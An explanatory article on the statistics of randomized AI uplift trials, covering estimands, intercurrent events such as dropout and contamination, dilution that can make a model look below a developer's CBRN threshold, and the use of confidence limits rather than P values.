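# Estimands and post-assignment events in randomized trials of AI uplift

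## What an uplift trial estimates

An uplift trial is a randomized study of how much access to AI changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative such as internet access alone. Researchers randomly assign participants to an arm with AI or an arm without it, give both arms the same task and compare how they do. The task might be a biology procedure, a simulated break-in to a computer network or a change to software. AI developers and governments use the results when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Other researchers run the same kind of trial to find out whether AI makes workers more productive.

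Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized controlled trials (RCTs). The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven asked at least in part whether a model could help an attacker in the worst case.

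An uplift trial estimates a difference between two conditions, and that difference can be positive, zero or negative. The name is a little misleading because "uplift" implies improvement, and as Paskov and colleagues point out, some of these studies find none. Usage also varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the RAND research institute, which counts any gain in human performance from AI access, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which links the word to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions, with no human participants.

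The uplift a trial estimates is also relative to what the control arm has. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, that the control arm in safety testing usually gets basic internet access and no AI assistance. They add that search engines now have AI built in, so an "internet only" control arm may still get some AI assistance. Other trials give the control arm human experts or older software, so they estimate a different uplift.

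After a trial begins, some participants quit, some who have the AI don't use it, and some in the control arm use a chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists these problems (attrition, differential compliance, and contamination) among the threats to internal validity, that is, to the claim that AI access caused the observed difference. These problems also make it unclear which difference the researchers wanted to estimate.

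### Potential outcomes and random assignment

A participant has two potential outcomes on a given task. Y(1) is the result she would get if assigned to AI, and Y(0) is the result she would get if assigned to work without it. If the task is one that people either complete or don't, each outcome is 1 for completion or 0 for non-completion, and the effect of AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, she would complete the task only if assigned to AI.

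Nobody can observe that difference, because she attempts the task under only one assignment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Having her attempt the task twice doesn't solve the problem, because what she learned the first time can affect her second attempt.

The statistical way around the problem is to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], rather than each person's effect. E means the average over everyone in the population. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the same as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Holland explains that this helps because some people can supply information about the first average and others about the second.

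Individual effects can differ from the average effect. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine the 20 members of Zeus's extended family and specify whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die if all had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six members and save six others. Similarly, the average effect of AI in an uplift trial could be zero even if AI helped some participants and hindered others.

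A raw comparison of death rates in the same family can mislead. *Chapter 2: Randomized Experiments*, a set of teaching notes on the book, supposes that 13 of the 20 family members had the transplant. Seven of those 13 died (54%), compared with three of the other seven (43%). The transplant looks harmful only because of who happened to be in each group; its average effect on these 20 people is zero.

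Random assignment deals with this. A coin toss has no connection with a person's skill, patience or prior knowledge, so on average the two arms contain the same mix of people, including on traits that nobody thought to measure. In the notation, let A be 1 for someone assigned to AI and 0 for someone assigned to control. Random assignment makes A independent of both Y(1) and Y(0), a property that statisticians call exchangeability. Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, set out two further conditions. Everyone must have had some chance of landing in either arm (positivity), and the result observed under an assignment must be that person's potential outcome for that assignment (consistency). Given all three, the average result in the AI arm estimates E[Y(1)], the average in the control arm estimates E[Y(0)], and the researchers can subtract:

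E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

The left side concerns potential outcomes that nobody can see in full, while the right side concerns results that the trial collects. Chance differences between the arms remain. They can be large at the median trial size of 110 participants, but they shrink as trials grow, and a confidence interval can express the uncertainty they cause.

The notation Y(1) assumes that a participant's result depends only on her own assignment and that "AI" is a single, well-defined treatment. Hernán and Robins call violations of these assumptions interference and multiple versions of treatment. Uplift trials are prone to both, because participants who know each other share tips across arms and developers update models mid-trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still planning its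 experiment.

Randomization balances the arms as assigned, but not groups that form afterwards. Excluding participants who quit, on the ground that they never gave the AI a proper try, can bias the comparison because quitting may itself depend on the arm. If AI keeps struggling participants going who would otherwise have given up, those who finish in the AI arm include a weaker group with no counterpart among those who finish in the control arm. The comparison then mixes the effect of AI with a difference between two sets of people, which in this case makes the AI look less useful than it was. The bias could as easily run the other way. It can also occur when dropout is equal in the two arms, because different kinds of people may have left each one.

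Limiting the analysis to a subgroup fixed before assignment, such as participants with prior programming experience, does not bias the comparison between arms, because assignment could not have changed that experience.

Trial statisticians use the term "full analysis set" for all randomized participants, analysed in the arm to which they were assigned. The "per-protocol set" includes only those who met the trial's attendance or adherence rules. Drury and colleagues report that drug regulators rewrote their guidance partly because of a long-standing worry that the per-protocol groups in different arms were no longer similar.

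### The regulators' framework

That guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. According to *The estimands framework*, a plain-language primer by Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places now require drug applications to follow the approach.

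The central distinction in the ICH guidance is between the estimand, the estimator and the estimate, which trial reports often fail to separate. The estimand is the precisely defined effect a trial sets out to estimate, the estimator is the calculation used to estimate it from trial data, and the estimate is the resulting number. For an uplift trial, the estimand might be the share of novices who would complete a task within a week if all of them were given AI, minus the share who would if none were. The estimator might be the completion rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, and the estimate might be 12 percentage points. ICH insists that the question come first and determine which data to collect and how to analyze them.

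An estimand has several attributes, and a change in any of them makes it a different estimand.

- **Treatment:** the conditions under comparison. "AI" is too vague here; which model, with which safeguards and for how long all matter, and so does what the control arm may use.
- **Population:** the people the question is about, such as biology novices or professional programmers.
- **Variable:** what the researchers record for each person, for example whether they completed the task by the deadline.
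- **Summary measure:** how the arms are compared, perhaps as a difference or a ratio of completion rates.

Kahan and colleagues add the handling of intercurrent events as a fifth attribute, whereas ICH incorporates many of these events into the first three. The difference is mostly organizational, since the estimand has to specify how these events are handled either way.

An intercurrent event happens after assignment and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. In a diabetes trial that Drury and colleagues discuss, patients took either semaglutide or a placebo, and those whose blood sugar stayed too high could have rescue medication. More placebo patients needed it. Comparing blood sugar at the end therefore compares semaglutide plus any rescue medication with placebo plus more rescue medication. This is a legitimate comparison, but it does not measure the effect of semaglutide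 alone. The same problem arises in an uplift trial when a control participant gives up on web searches and turns to a chatbot.

The guideline dates these events from the start of treatment. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, a list of points that need clarifying, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) ask whether they should be dated from assignment instead. Assignment seems the better choice for uplift trials, because a participant who learns that she is in the control arm may leave before she has read the task.

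Missing data are outcomes that the estimand requires but nobody collected, and they are distinct from intercurrent events. An intercurrent event can occur without missing data, as when a participant stops using the AI but still hands in her work. Data can also be missing without an intercurrent event, for example if the researchers lose a finished submission. Both may occur when someone gives up and then stops answering emails. ICH states explicitly that withdrawal from a study is not in itself an intercurrent event, although one may have come before it.

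Whether a blank outcome counts as missing data depends on the estimand. If the estimand counts giving up as failure, the outcome of a participant who quits is known. If the estimand is how participants would have done had they carried on, the quitter's outcome is missing and has to be inferred using assumptions. Some outcomes do not exist at all, such as the time taken to finish a task that a participant never finished.

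ICH offers five strategies for building an intercurrent event into an estimand:

- The **treatment policy strategy** uses everyone's outcome by assigned arm, whether or not the event occurred.
- The **composite strategy** builds the event into the outcome, for example by counting quitting as failure.
- The **hypothetical strategy** asks what the outcome would have been in a stated scenario in which the event did not occur.
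- The **while-on-treatment strategy** uses only what happened before the event.
- The **principal stratum strategy** confines the question to people who would behave in a particular way under both assignments, such as those who would stay in the trial whichever arm they were in.

Kahan and colleagues show how much these strategies can differ using a made-up patient who scores 3 after one month, stops treatment, and scores 5 after two months. The treatment policy strategy uses the 5, and the while-on-treatment strategy uses the 3. A composite strategy that gives zero to everyone who stops treatment uses 0. The hypothetical strategy uses the 9 the patient would have scored by continuing treatment, which no real trial could have recorded. The principal stratum strategy excludes this patient if it concerns people who would not stop treatment.

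Researchers can choose among these estimands without noticing. The primer describes an asthma trial reported as "intention to treat", the traditional name for analysing everyone as assigned. Its analysts had excluded all measurements taken after patients stopped the drug or received rescue treatment, and their statistical model in effect filled in what those measurements would have been if neither had happened. A reader would have taken the result for a treatment policy effect, but it was a hypothetical effect.

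Each strategy applies to a type of event, so one trial can use several, such as composite for quitting and treatment policy for participants who ignore the AI. Kahan and colleagues note that, with complete outcomes, the treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment strategies rely mainly on randomization, whereas the hypothetical and principal stratum strategies depend on assumptions that the trial's own data cannot verify. Regulators often favor treatment policy, but it may not suit a trial about misuse, because attackers may be far more persistent than paid volunteers.

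### An invented trial

A hypothetical trial with 200 participants, 100 in each arm, illustrates the differences. The outcome is whether a participant completes a task. Anyone may quit, and those who quit do not complete it. In this example, we know how each participant would behave under both assignments, which is hidden in a real trial. Groups defined by that behavior are called principal strata.

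| Principal stratum | People in each arm | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay in either arm (always-stayers) | 60 | 40% | 30% |
| Would stay only with AI | 20 | 15% | 10%, had they persisted |
| Would quit in either arm | 20 | 10%, had they persisted | 5%, had they persisted |

To simplify the arithmetic, the example splits each stratum exactly evenly between the arms, although real randomization would do so only approximately. It also omits a possible fourth stratum, people who would stay only without AI, perhaps because the tool annoyed them.

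In the AI arm, the 80 people in the first two strata stay. Of these, 27 succeed: 24 of the 60 always-stayers and 3 of the 20 who stay only because they have AI. In the control arm, only the 60 always-stayers remain, and 18 of them succeed. The percentages marked "had they persisted" do not appear in the results because the people they describe left.

Researchers cannot observe the strata in a real trial. To place someone in a stratum, they would have to know whether she would have stayed in the other arm, which is the fundamental problem again, applied to quitting instead of success. The records of the 80 people who stayed in the AI arm don't identify the 20 who would have quit without the AI. The researchers know only that the AI arm had 80 stayers and 27 successes out of 100 people, and the other arm had 60 stayers and 18 successes out of 100. From those counts they can reach several answers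 to how much the AI helped, depending on whether the estimand concerns everyone assigned, only the always-stayers, or a world in which nobody quit.

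## Turning a safety question into an estimand

The right choice among the invented trial's answers depends on whose use of the model worries the researchers. Security analysts describe this in a threat model, which sets out who might act, their motive, skill, time and money, and what harm they would try to cause.

Most parts of a threat model correspond to an attribute of the estimand. The actor's skill determines the population. Her time, money and other tools determine the two conditions under comparison and the deadline. The harm determines what the variable stands in for, since no trial can let participants build a weapon. Her motive is relevant to the intercurrent events because it governs what she would do when the work goes badly. The summary measure depends more on the decision the result will inform than on the actor.

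In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did much of this translation for Amazon. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) scenarios, with or without a pre-release model, and specialists graded the plans. For the biological scenario, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a biology degree. This excluded people with no training, who could not act on a model's guidance, and people with more training, who could plan an attack without it. The attacker was a lone actor with $7,500 in three of the scenarios and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one.

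Leaving out people with more training is debatable. Novices far outnumber experts, which is a good reason to study them. But someone with partial expertise who lacks one skill may benefit from a model long before a novice does, and a result for novices provides little evidence about her.

Motive is the hardest part to reproduce. Participants read a one-page profile of the attacker's life and grievances, which can shape the plan they write but probably does little to make them persist as he would. The first session also lasted only six hours. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this in the grading. They told the specialists that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and that a terse plan should not lose marks if its writer could probably have filled in the details with more time. They also asked the specialists to grade each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded. Both instructions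 amount to a hypothetical strategy built into the variable and applied through the graders' judgment.

### What developers' thresholds specify

A team planning an uplift trial might look for its estimand in a developer's safety framework, which describes the capabilities that would make the company add safeguards. The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's biological threshold appears in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The last row gives the rule that Gupta and colleagues used for Amazon.

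| Developer and risk | Who receives help | How much help crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | The model can "significantly help" them obtain and deploy a weapon | No baseline in the threshold's wording |
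| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model substitutes for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Amazon, as applied by Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with some training | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of a metric's range | Public tools such as a search engine |

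The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google thresholds do not specify an estimand. They include an actor and usually a baseline, but not an effect size, a deadline, a summary measure or how to handle people who give up. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds also change; in May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

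The wording suggests different estimands. Google's "expected harm" is an average over everyone who might act, including people who would fail or lose interest. OpenAI's "enables" describes someone who would succeed only with the model. No trial can identify such people individually, but if AI never causes anyone to fail, their share of the population equals the difference between the success rates with and without the model. The baselines also matter because search engines now include AI, so a trial run today will tend to understate uplift relative to the tools of 2021.

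Gupta and colleagues come closest to a full specification and name two estimands. Generative uplift is the difference between plans that people write with the model from the start and plans that people write without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when participants return on a second day and revise their own plans with the model. No participants returned to revise their plans without the model, so revisionist uplift combines the benefit of the model with the benefit of four more hours of work. Neither estimand includes a strategy for participants who walked out or failed to return, and the paper counts only "usable" red teams.

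Developers usually give their verdicts on particular models in words too. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, a judgment held "with some uncertainty". Three months earlier it had placed Claude Mythos 5 below the same threshold while writing that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Those two claims about Mythos 5 are consistent only if the threshold requires more than significant uplift, and a reader can't tell how much more.

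### Three questions and their strategies

**How many more people would succeed if a developer released the model?** This question covers everyone who would attempt the task, including people who would make little effort. Someone who gives up has not succeeded, so a composite strategy counts her as a failure. Someone who ignores the model in the trial would presumably also ignore it after a release, so a treatment policy strategy uses whatever result she gets. In the invented trial, the answer is 27% minus 18%, or 9 percentage points.

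For this question, people in the control arm may use any other AI they would have without the release. The trial still doesn't measure whether the release would lead more people to try the task, because researchers recruit the participants and assign the task to them.

**How much does AI help a determined person who will not give up?** This question points to a hypothetical strategy for quitting, which compares how participants would have done with and without AI if they had all carried on. In the invented trial, 29% would then have succeeded with AI and 21% without it, a difference of 8 percentage points. An alternative is to estimate the effect in the principal stratum of always-stayers, the participants who would carry on whether or not they had AI. Among them the difference is 10 points. The three answers are close only because the example is not an extreme one.

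The hypothetical and always-stayer versions both describe trial participants, not attackers, and the choice between them depends on where an attacker's determination comes from. If people who persist in trials are more careful or skilled, and attackers resemble them, always-stayers are the better model. If ideology could make almost anyone persist, the hypothetical version fits better.

The scenario also needs spelling out. *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (European Medicines Agency, 2020) gives the example "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If nobody had quit" is at least as vague. Participants might have stayed because of a large bonus, because the laboratory opened on weekends, or because the deadline was months away. A bonus could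 also make participants work harder, which would change the results of people who would have stayed anyway.

**May a developer say that uplift is below its threshold?** The developer wants to rule out a large effect, so an estimand that makes the arms look alike for reasons peculiar to the trial is a poor choice. The rest of the choice should depend on the threat model in the threshold. For Google's "expected harm", the release question is a reasonable starting point. For Anthropic's well-funded team of PhDs, the determined-person question is closer, and a trial of lone undergraduates does not answer it at any sample size. If the threshold's wording does not make clear which question applies, the developer ought to show that uplift is below the threshold under both.

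### Whether an attacker would quit too

The main argument for a treatment policy strategy is that it preserves the comparability between groups that randomization provides, without requiring anyone to guess how participants who quit would have done had they stayed. A hypothetical strategy requires that guess, which may be worse than the problem it solves.

Real actors also fail to follow through. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release a chemical, biological or radiological agent. About 55% of the chemical plots (214 of 387) ended in actual use, compared with 26% of the biological plots (23 of 89) and 7% of the radiological ones (3 of 42). The remaining plots include arrests and technical failures as well as changes of heart, so these figures do not measure how often plotters quit, but they make it hard to assume that anyone who starts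 will finish.

The argument against counting dropouts as failures is that trial participants quit for reasons unrelated to the threat. A student on an hourly wage leaves because she has exams or is bored, but an attacker who has held a grievance for years will work around exams. Researchers who count the student as a failure are treating her exams or boredom as a limit on how much AI can help an attacker.

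Health agencies have had a similar dispute over cancer trials, in which control patients often switch to the new drug once their disease worsens. *Is intention to treat still the gold standard* (Morga, Latimer and Scott, 2023) compares the German and English positions. The German institute IQWiG generally accepts only treatment policy and composite strategies for a main analysis. It rejected an analysis of the melanoma drug dabrafenib that adjusted for switching, because nobody could check its assumptions. NICE, which assesses drugs for England and Wales, accepted an adjusted analysis of the cancer drug sunitinib in 2009 and later issued guidance on the methods. According to the paper, agencies that accept adjusted analyses want to know what would happen if patients received the treatments they would get in ordinary practice.

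NICE's reasoning suggests asking whether each departure would also have happened outside the trial. The answer depends on the reason for the departure. ICH allows researchers to define "stopped because of side effects" and "stopped because the drug didn't work" as different intercurrent events with different strategies, provided that they record the reasons accurately.

When a participant quits because the task looks hopeless, quitting should count as part of the outcome. ICH makes the same point about drug trials, where a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that she cannot do well on it. An attacker may also stop after ten failed experiments he can't explain, and AI could change whether he does.

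One way AI can provide uplift is by keeping people from giving up. In the invented trial, three of the people who stayed only because they had AI succeeded. Two of those successes came from persistence alone, since 10% of this group would have succeeded without AI had they carried on. An analysis restricted to always-stayers excludes all three successes, which is appropriate for an attacker who would have carried on without AI but not for one who might have stopped.

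Quitting because of the study's schedule, for example because the laboratory closes at six or the final session clashes with an exam, is an artefact of the trial. Threat models don't include these constraints, so a hypothetical strategy is the natural choice. The hypothetical scenario is also fairly modest, since it supposes only that the same person, with the same ability, could attend. ICH asks sponsors to justify any hypothetical scenario as relevant to the decision, and this one is easier to defend than one in which a demoralized participant stays motivated.

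Boredom is harder to classify. Tedious work can discourage attackers as well as students, and AI may make it less tedious, but students have much less reason to persist. Participants may also misreport their reasons for quitting. Someone who has lost hope of succeeding may find it easier to mention her exams, and if hopelessness is more common without AI, more of these misreported reasons will come from the control arm. An analysis by reason should therefore report how the result changes when doubtful cases move from one category to the other.

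### A complete estimand

For a threshold about novices and a known biological task, a full statement might read:

> The population is adults who have passed a university biology course and have never worked in a laboratory. The estimand is the percentage who would complete the whole task within eight weeks with the internet and a fixed version of the model, without its safeguards, minus the percentage who would complete it with the internet and no generative AI. Participants who give up because the task seems too hard, too slow or too dull count as not completing it. Those who have the model but use it little or not at all count with whatever result they reach. For participants who leave or miss sessions because of exams, illness, travel or the study's timetable, the result is the one they would have reached if they could have worked the same total hours at times that suited them. For control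 participants who use generative AI, the result is the one they would have reached if they could not have obtained it.

This estimand combines composite, treatment policy and hypothetical strategies. Each choice is debatable. A team worried about a fanatic might move dullness to the hypothetical clause. A team worried about someone who would spend months learning to get the most from a model might do the same with light use of the AI. Stating the estimand at least makes these disagreements visible before anyone sees the data.

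The estimand may also be too ambitious to estimate reliably. ICH advises sponsors to agree that reliable estimation is possible before they settle on an estimand. If only a treatment policy effect can be estimated reliably, ICH recommends also presenting the more relevant effect, with its limitations. For each event handled by the treatment policy strategy, researchers can also report how often it occurred in each arm. Readers will interpret a small effect differently if they know that a third of the AI arm barely opened the model.

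### Why dilution reassures falsely

When participants ignore the AI, obtain it despite their assignment or leave for unrelated reasons, the two arms usually become more alike, which statisticians call dilution. Dilution is tolerable in a trial meant to show a benefit. A company with a new drug has to show a difference, and an analysis that shrinks the difference makes that harder, so a positive result is more convincing. This is much of the reason regulators have been comfortable with the treatment policy strategy.

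When people read a trial as evidence of no uplift, the same shrinkage favors the developer. Drug regulators face this problem in non-inferiority trials, where a company tries to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. If patients in both arms stop their drugs or add a third one, their results converge, and the new drug looks as good as the old one. ICH warns that the full analysis set is "generally not conservative" in these trials and that treatment policy estimands raise similar issues. It suggests that sponsors may instead construct an estimand that directly addresses these events and prioritizes sensitivity to differences.

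An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that 30% of people would complete a task if they persisted and used AI, and 15% would if they persisted without it. The uplift for a determined user is 15 points, and a developer has set its threshold at 10. Now suppose that a quarter of the AI arm never really uses the model, 15% of the control arm secretly uses a chatbot of equal quality, and a fifth of each arm leaves for exams and is counted as failing. If none of this is related to ability, the expected success rates are 21% in the AI arm and 13.8% in the control arm. The difference is 15 × (0.75 − 0.15) × 0.8, or 7.2 points, which is below the threshold.

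The estimate is now below the threshold, and a larger trial would increase confidence in this misleading result. With 2,000 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.9 to 9.5 points, so the developer could report that uplift was under 10 points, although a determined user would gain 15.

Whether 7.2 is a mistake depends on the question. If the public would ignore the model as often as the participants did, and would drop out for exams as often, an estimate of the effect of release should include most of the shrinkage. Using the same estimate for a determined user would be a mistake. Dropout can also exaggerate uplift. If control participants leave because they are disappointed at not getting the AI, and they count as failures, the gap between the arms grows.

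People do read null results as reassurance. The Active Site trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI and found no significant effect on completion of its core laboratory tasks. One of the people who ran the trial wrote, in a post published by the AI evaluation organization METR, that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after the result. The author thinks the update was justified but warns that such trials may understate what a model can do in the world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. About 40% never uploaded an image, though pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the AI diagnose it.

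Tests without a control arm can have a related fault. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1, estimates that human experts had two to ten times the model's resources in a biological design task that compared the two. Unequal resources like these can make a model look further from replacing an expert than it is.

### The upper limit and the P value

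A P value measures how surprising the data would be if AI had no effect, so a large one does not show that the effect is small. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 20.5 points, and at the upper end AI would more than double the success rate. Because P is about 0.13, a press release could still report "no significant uplift".

A claim that uplift is below a threshold depends on the upper limit of the confidence interval. A developer with a threshold of 10 points could make the claim if the upper limit were 8, even if the lower limit were 2 and the effect therefore statistically significant. If the upper limit were 20.5, the developer could not make the claim, whatever the P value. Regulators judge non-inferiority in the same way. This reverses the usual incentive, because a small trial produces a wide interval and is therefore less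 likely to support the claim.

The required sample sizes are large. If AI has no effect and 20% of people succeed in each arm, a trial needs about 250 people per arm, more than four times the median size that Paskov and colleagues found, for an 80% chance of an upper limit below 10 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues summarize a 2024 RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly (P = 0.64), but with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a large effect.

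The Amazon rule puts the burden of proof on showing uplift. Gupta and colleagues declare material uplift only if some metric shows a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of its range, after a correction for multiple comparisons, in both the generative and the revisionist analysis. Any other result counts as below the threshold. If the true gain on a metric were exactly 10% of its range, the estimate would fall short about half the time by chance, however many people took part. If the errors in the two analyses were independent, that metric would meet the threshold in both only about a quarter of the time.

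A high bar makes sense for a researcher who wants to avoid reporting a spurious effect. For a safety decision, it would be better to declare the model under the threshold only if the upper limit were below 10% of the range. Amazon was more cautious than its rule required. It added safeguards where results met or approached the threshold, most notably for radiological risks, and then retested the model.

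The upper limit of an interval accounts only for chance, so the interval is of little use unless the estimand is right. In the dilution example, the upper limit was 9.5 points, which was still wrong for a determined user.

### Difference or ratio

Researchers can compare success rates by subtraction, which gives a risk difference, or by division, which gives a risk ratio. The choice matters little unless success is rare, when a small difference can also be a large ratio. Increases from 1% to 3% and from 30% to 32% are both differences of 2 percentage points, but the first has a risk ratio of 3 and the second about 1.07.

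For the release question, the difference is the natural measure because it converts directly into a number of people. If 1,000 people attempted the task, either increase would mean 20 more successes. A ratio cannot give that number without the baseline rate, since tripling the chance of success could mean 2 extra successes among those 1,000 people or 200.

Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. If 3 of 100 people succeed with AI and 1 of 100 without it, the ratio is 3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 28. One more success in the control arm would halve the estimate. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

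The ratio may carry over better than the difference from the trial to the real world. Without AI, novices with a few weeks in a borrowed laboratory might succeed 1% of the time, and a patient attacker 10% of the time. If AI triples the novices' success rate, the trial shows a difference of 2 percentage points. If AI multiplies the attacker's rate by about the same factor, the attacker gains about 20 points, and the trial's difference badly understates the danger. There is little evidence on whether the factor is constant.

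Dilution also affects the two measures differently. If a fifth of each arm leaves for exams and counts as failing, success rates of 30% and 15% become 24% and 12%. The difference falls from 15 points to 12, while the ratio stays at 2. Both measures shrink when participants ignore the AI or obtain it against the rules.

Published uplift studies use different measures. In the list of past studies compiled by Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic reported ratios in 2025 of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from about eight to ten participants per condition, while other studies compared average scores or completion rates. In 2026, Anthropic ran a virology protocol uplift trial for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model, and people using it made 4.3 critical failures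 on average, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model. These are large improvements, but neither measure is a success rate. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, an average of 4.3 could mean that nobody succeeded, or that a few people made none and the rest made many.

For a trial with a success-or-failure outcome, it is safest to report the percentage who succeeded in each arm, so that readers can calculate either measure, and to set the threshold with the baseline success rate in mind. A limit of ten percentage points might be sensible for a task that a third of novices can already do, but for a task that 1% can do, it would let the success rate rise almost elevenfold before the developer had to act.

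## Listing, recording and reducing the events that follow assignment

Researchers need to know who left a trial and why before they can count people who quit in frustration as failures and treat people who left for exams differently. This information is hard to reconstruct afterwards, so a team needs to list the likely events and set up a way to record them before the first participant arrives.

The table covers nine events that can occur in uplift trials. Some are intercurrent events, some only produce missing data, and others are part of the outcome because they are ways of failing at the task. A few are steps on the causal path from AI access to the result, as when participants work longer because the AI makes the work less frustrating. An analysis that removes such a step also removes part of AI's effect. The right classification often depends on the estimand.

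| Event | What it is | Records that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving before starting | Intercurrent event if the participant knew her arm; otherwise only missing data | When she learned her arm, withdrew and first attended |
| Leaving midway | Intercurrent event; also missing data if the estimand needs the result she would have reached by staying | Attendance, last work handed in, reason for leaving |
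| Staying but abandoning a task | Part of the outcome if the outcome is completion; intercurrent event if it is time taken, since no completion time exists | Start and stop times, a form for giving up |
| Never reaching a task because an earlier one failed | Part of the outcome for the whole sequence; intercurrent event for the later task alone | Result and time at each step |
| Not using the assigned AI | Step on the causal path if the estimand concerns access; intercurrent event if it concerns use | Logs of queries, uploads and time with the AI |
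| Contamination | Intercurrent event, unless the estimand lets the control arm use other AI | Device and network logs, exit survey |
| Unequal effort | Step on the causal path if working with AI changes motivation; intercurrent event if disappointment or rivalry over the assignment does | Hours actively worked, questions about motivation |
| Model refusals | Step on the causal path for a model with safeguards; intercurrent event if the estimand specifies a model without them | Chat logs with refusals marked |
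| A new model arriving mid-trial | Intercurrent event for participants already at work | Model version for each response, dates of work and of releases |

### Cases that need care

Excluding participants who withdraw before learning their arm does not bias the comparison, because the assignment cannot have caused them to leave. Participants who know they are in the control arm may leave because of it, so excluding them can bias the comparison. Researchers can prevent most early withdrawals from causing bias by announcing the arms at the start of the first session instead of by email a week earlier.

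Lost results need a similar distinction. Fletcher and colleagues report that trial statisticians disagree about mishandled laboratory samples. Some call the mishandling an intercurrent event, while others say that the result existed but nobody measured it. In an uplift trial, the answer depends on whether the participant caused the loss. Her result is missing if the laboratory's freezer fails, but if she stored the sample badly, the loss counts as part of her performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds an intermediate case, in which one participant contaminates a shared laboratory hood and ruins the next user's work. An equipment log would let researchers distinguish this from the next user's own mistakes.

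When a task has several steps, comparing the arms only among people who reached a later step can be misleading. Suppose 100 people in each arm attempt a two-step task. With AI, 60 pass the first step and 30 of those pass the second. Without AI, 30 pass the first step and 18 of those pass the second. Among people who reach the second step, 50% pass with AI and 60% without. AI may have lowered the pass rate by bringing weaker participants to that step, rather than by hindering people there. Of everyone in each arm, 30% complete both steps with AI and 18% without.

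To study the second step alone, researchers can start everyone on it with ready-made materials, whether or not they passed the first. This restores the comparison between the arms, but participants then begin the second step without having solved the first step's problems themselves, which an attacker would have had to do.

Logs record whether a participant used the AI, but not how well she used it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best available help. A trial can therefore understate what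 a skilled user would achieve, even if every participant opens the chatbot every day. Where a model can attempt the task alone, running it alone is an inexpensive way to check the size of this gap, but that isn't possible for most hands-on laboratory work.

Differences in effort are harder to classify because the same log can have several explanations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two reactions to being in the control arm. In resentful demoralization, control participants make less effort because they did not get the AI, which exaggerates uplift. In compensatory rivalry, they work harder to show that they can manage without it, which hides uplift. Both are reactions to the trial, and an attacker without AI has no reason to react in either way. But if participants work longer because the AI keeps solving their problems, an attacker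 with AI might do the same.

Recorded hours cannot separate these explanations, though a short questionnaire soon after participants learn their arm might. The guidelines recommend reporting results both with and without an adjustment for time spent. The adjusted figure is not in general the effect of AI at equal effort. Assignment can affect how long people work, so participants in the two arms who worked equal hours may be different kinds of people.

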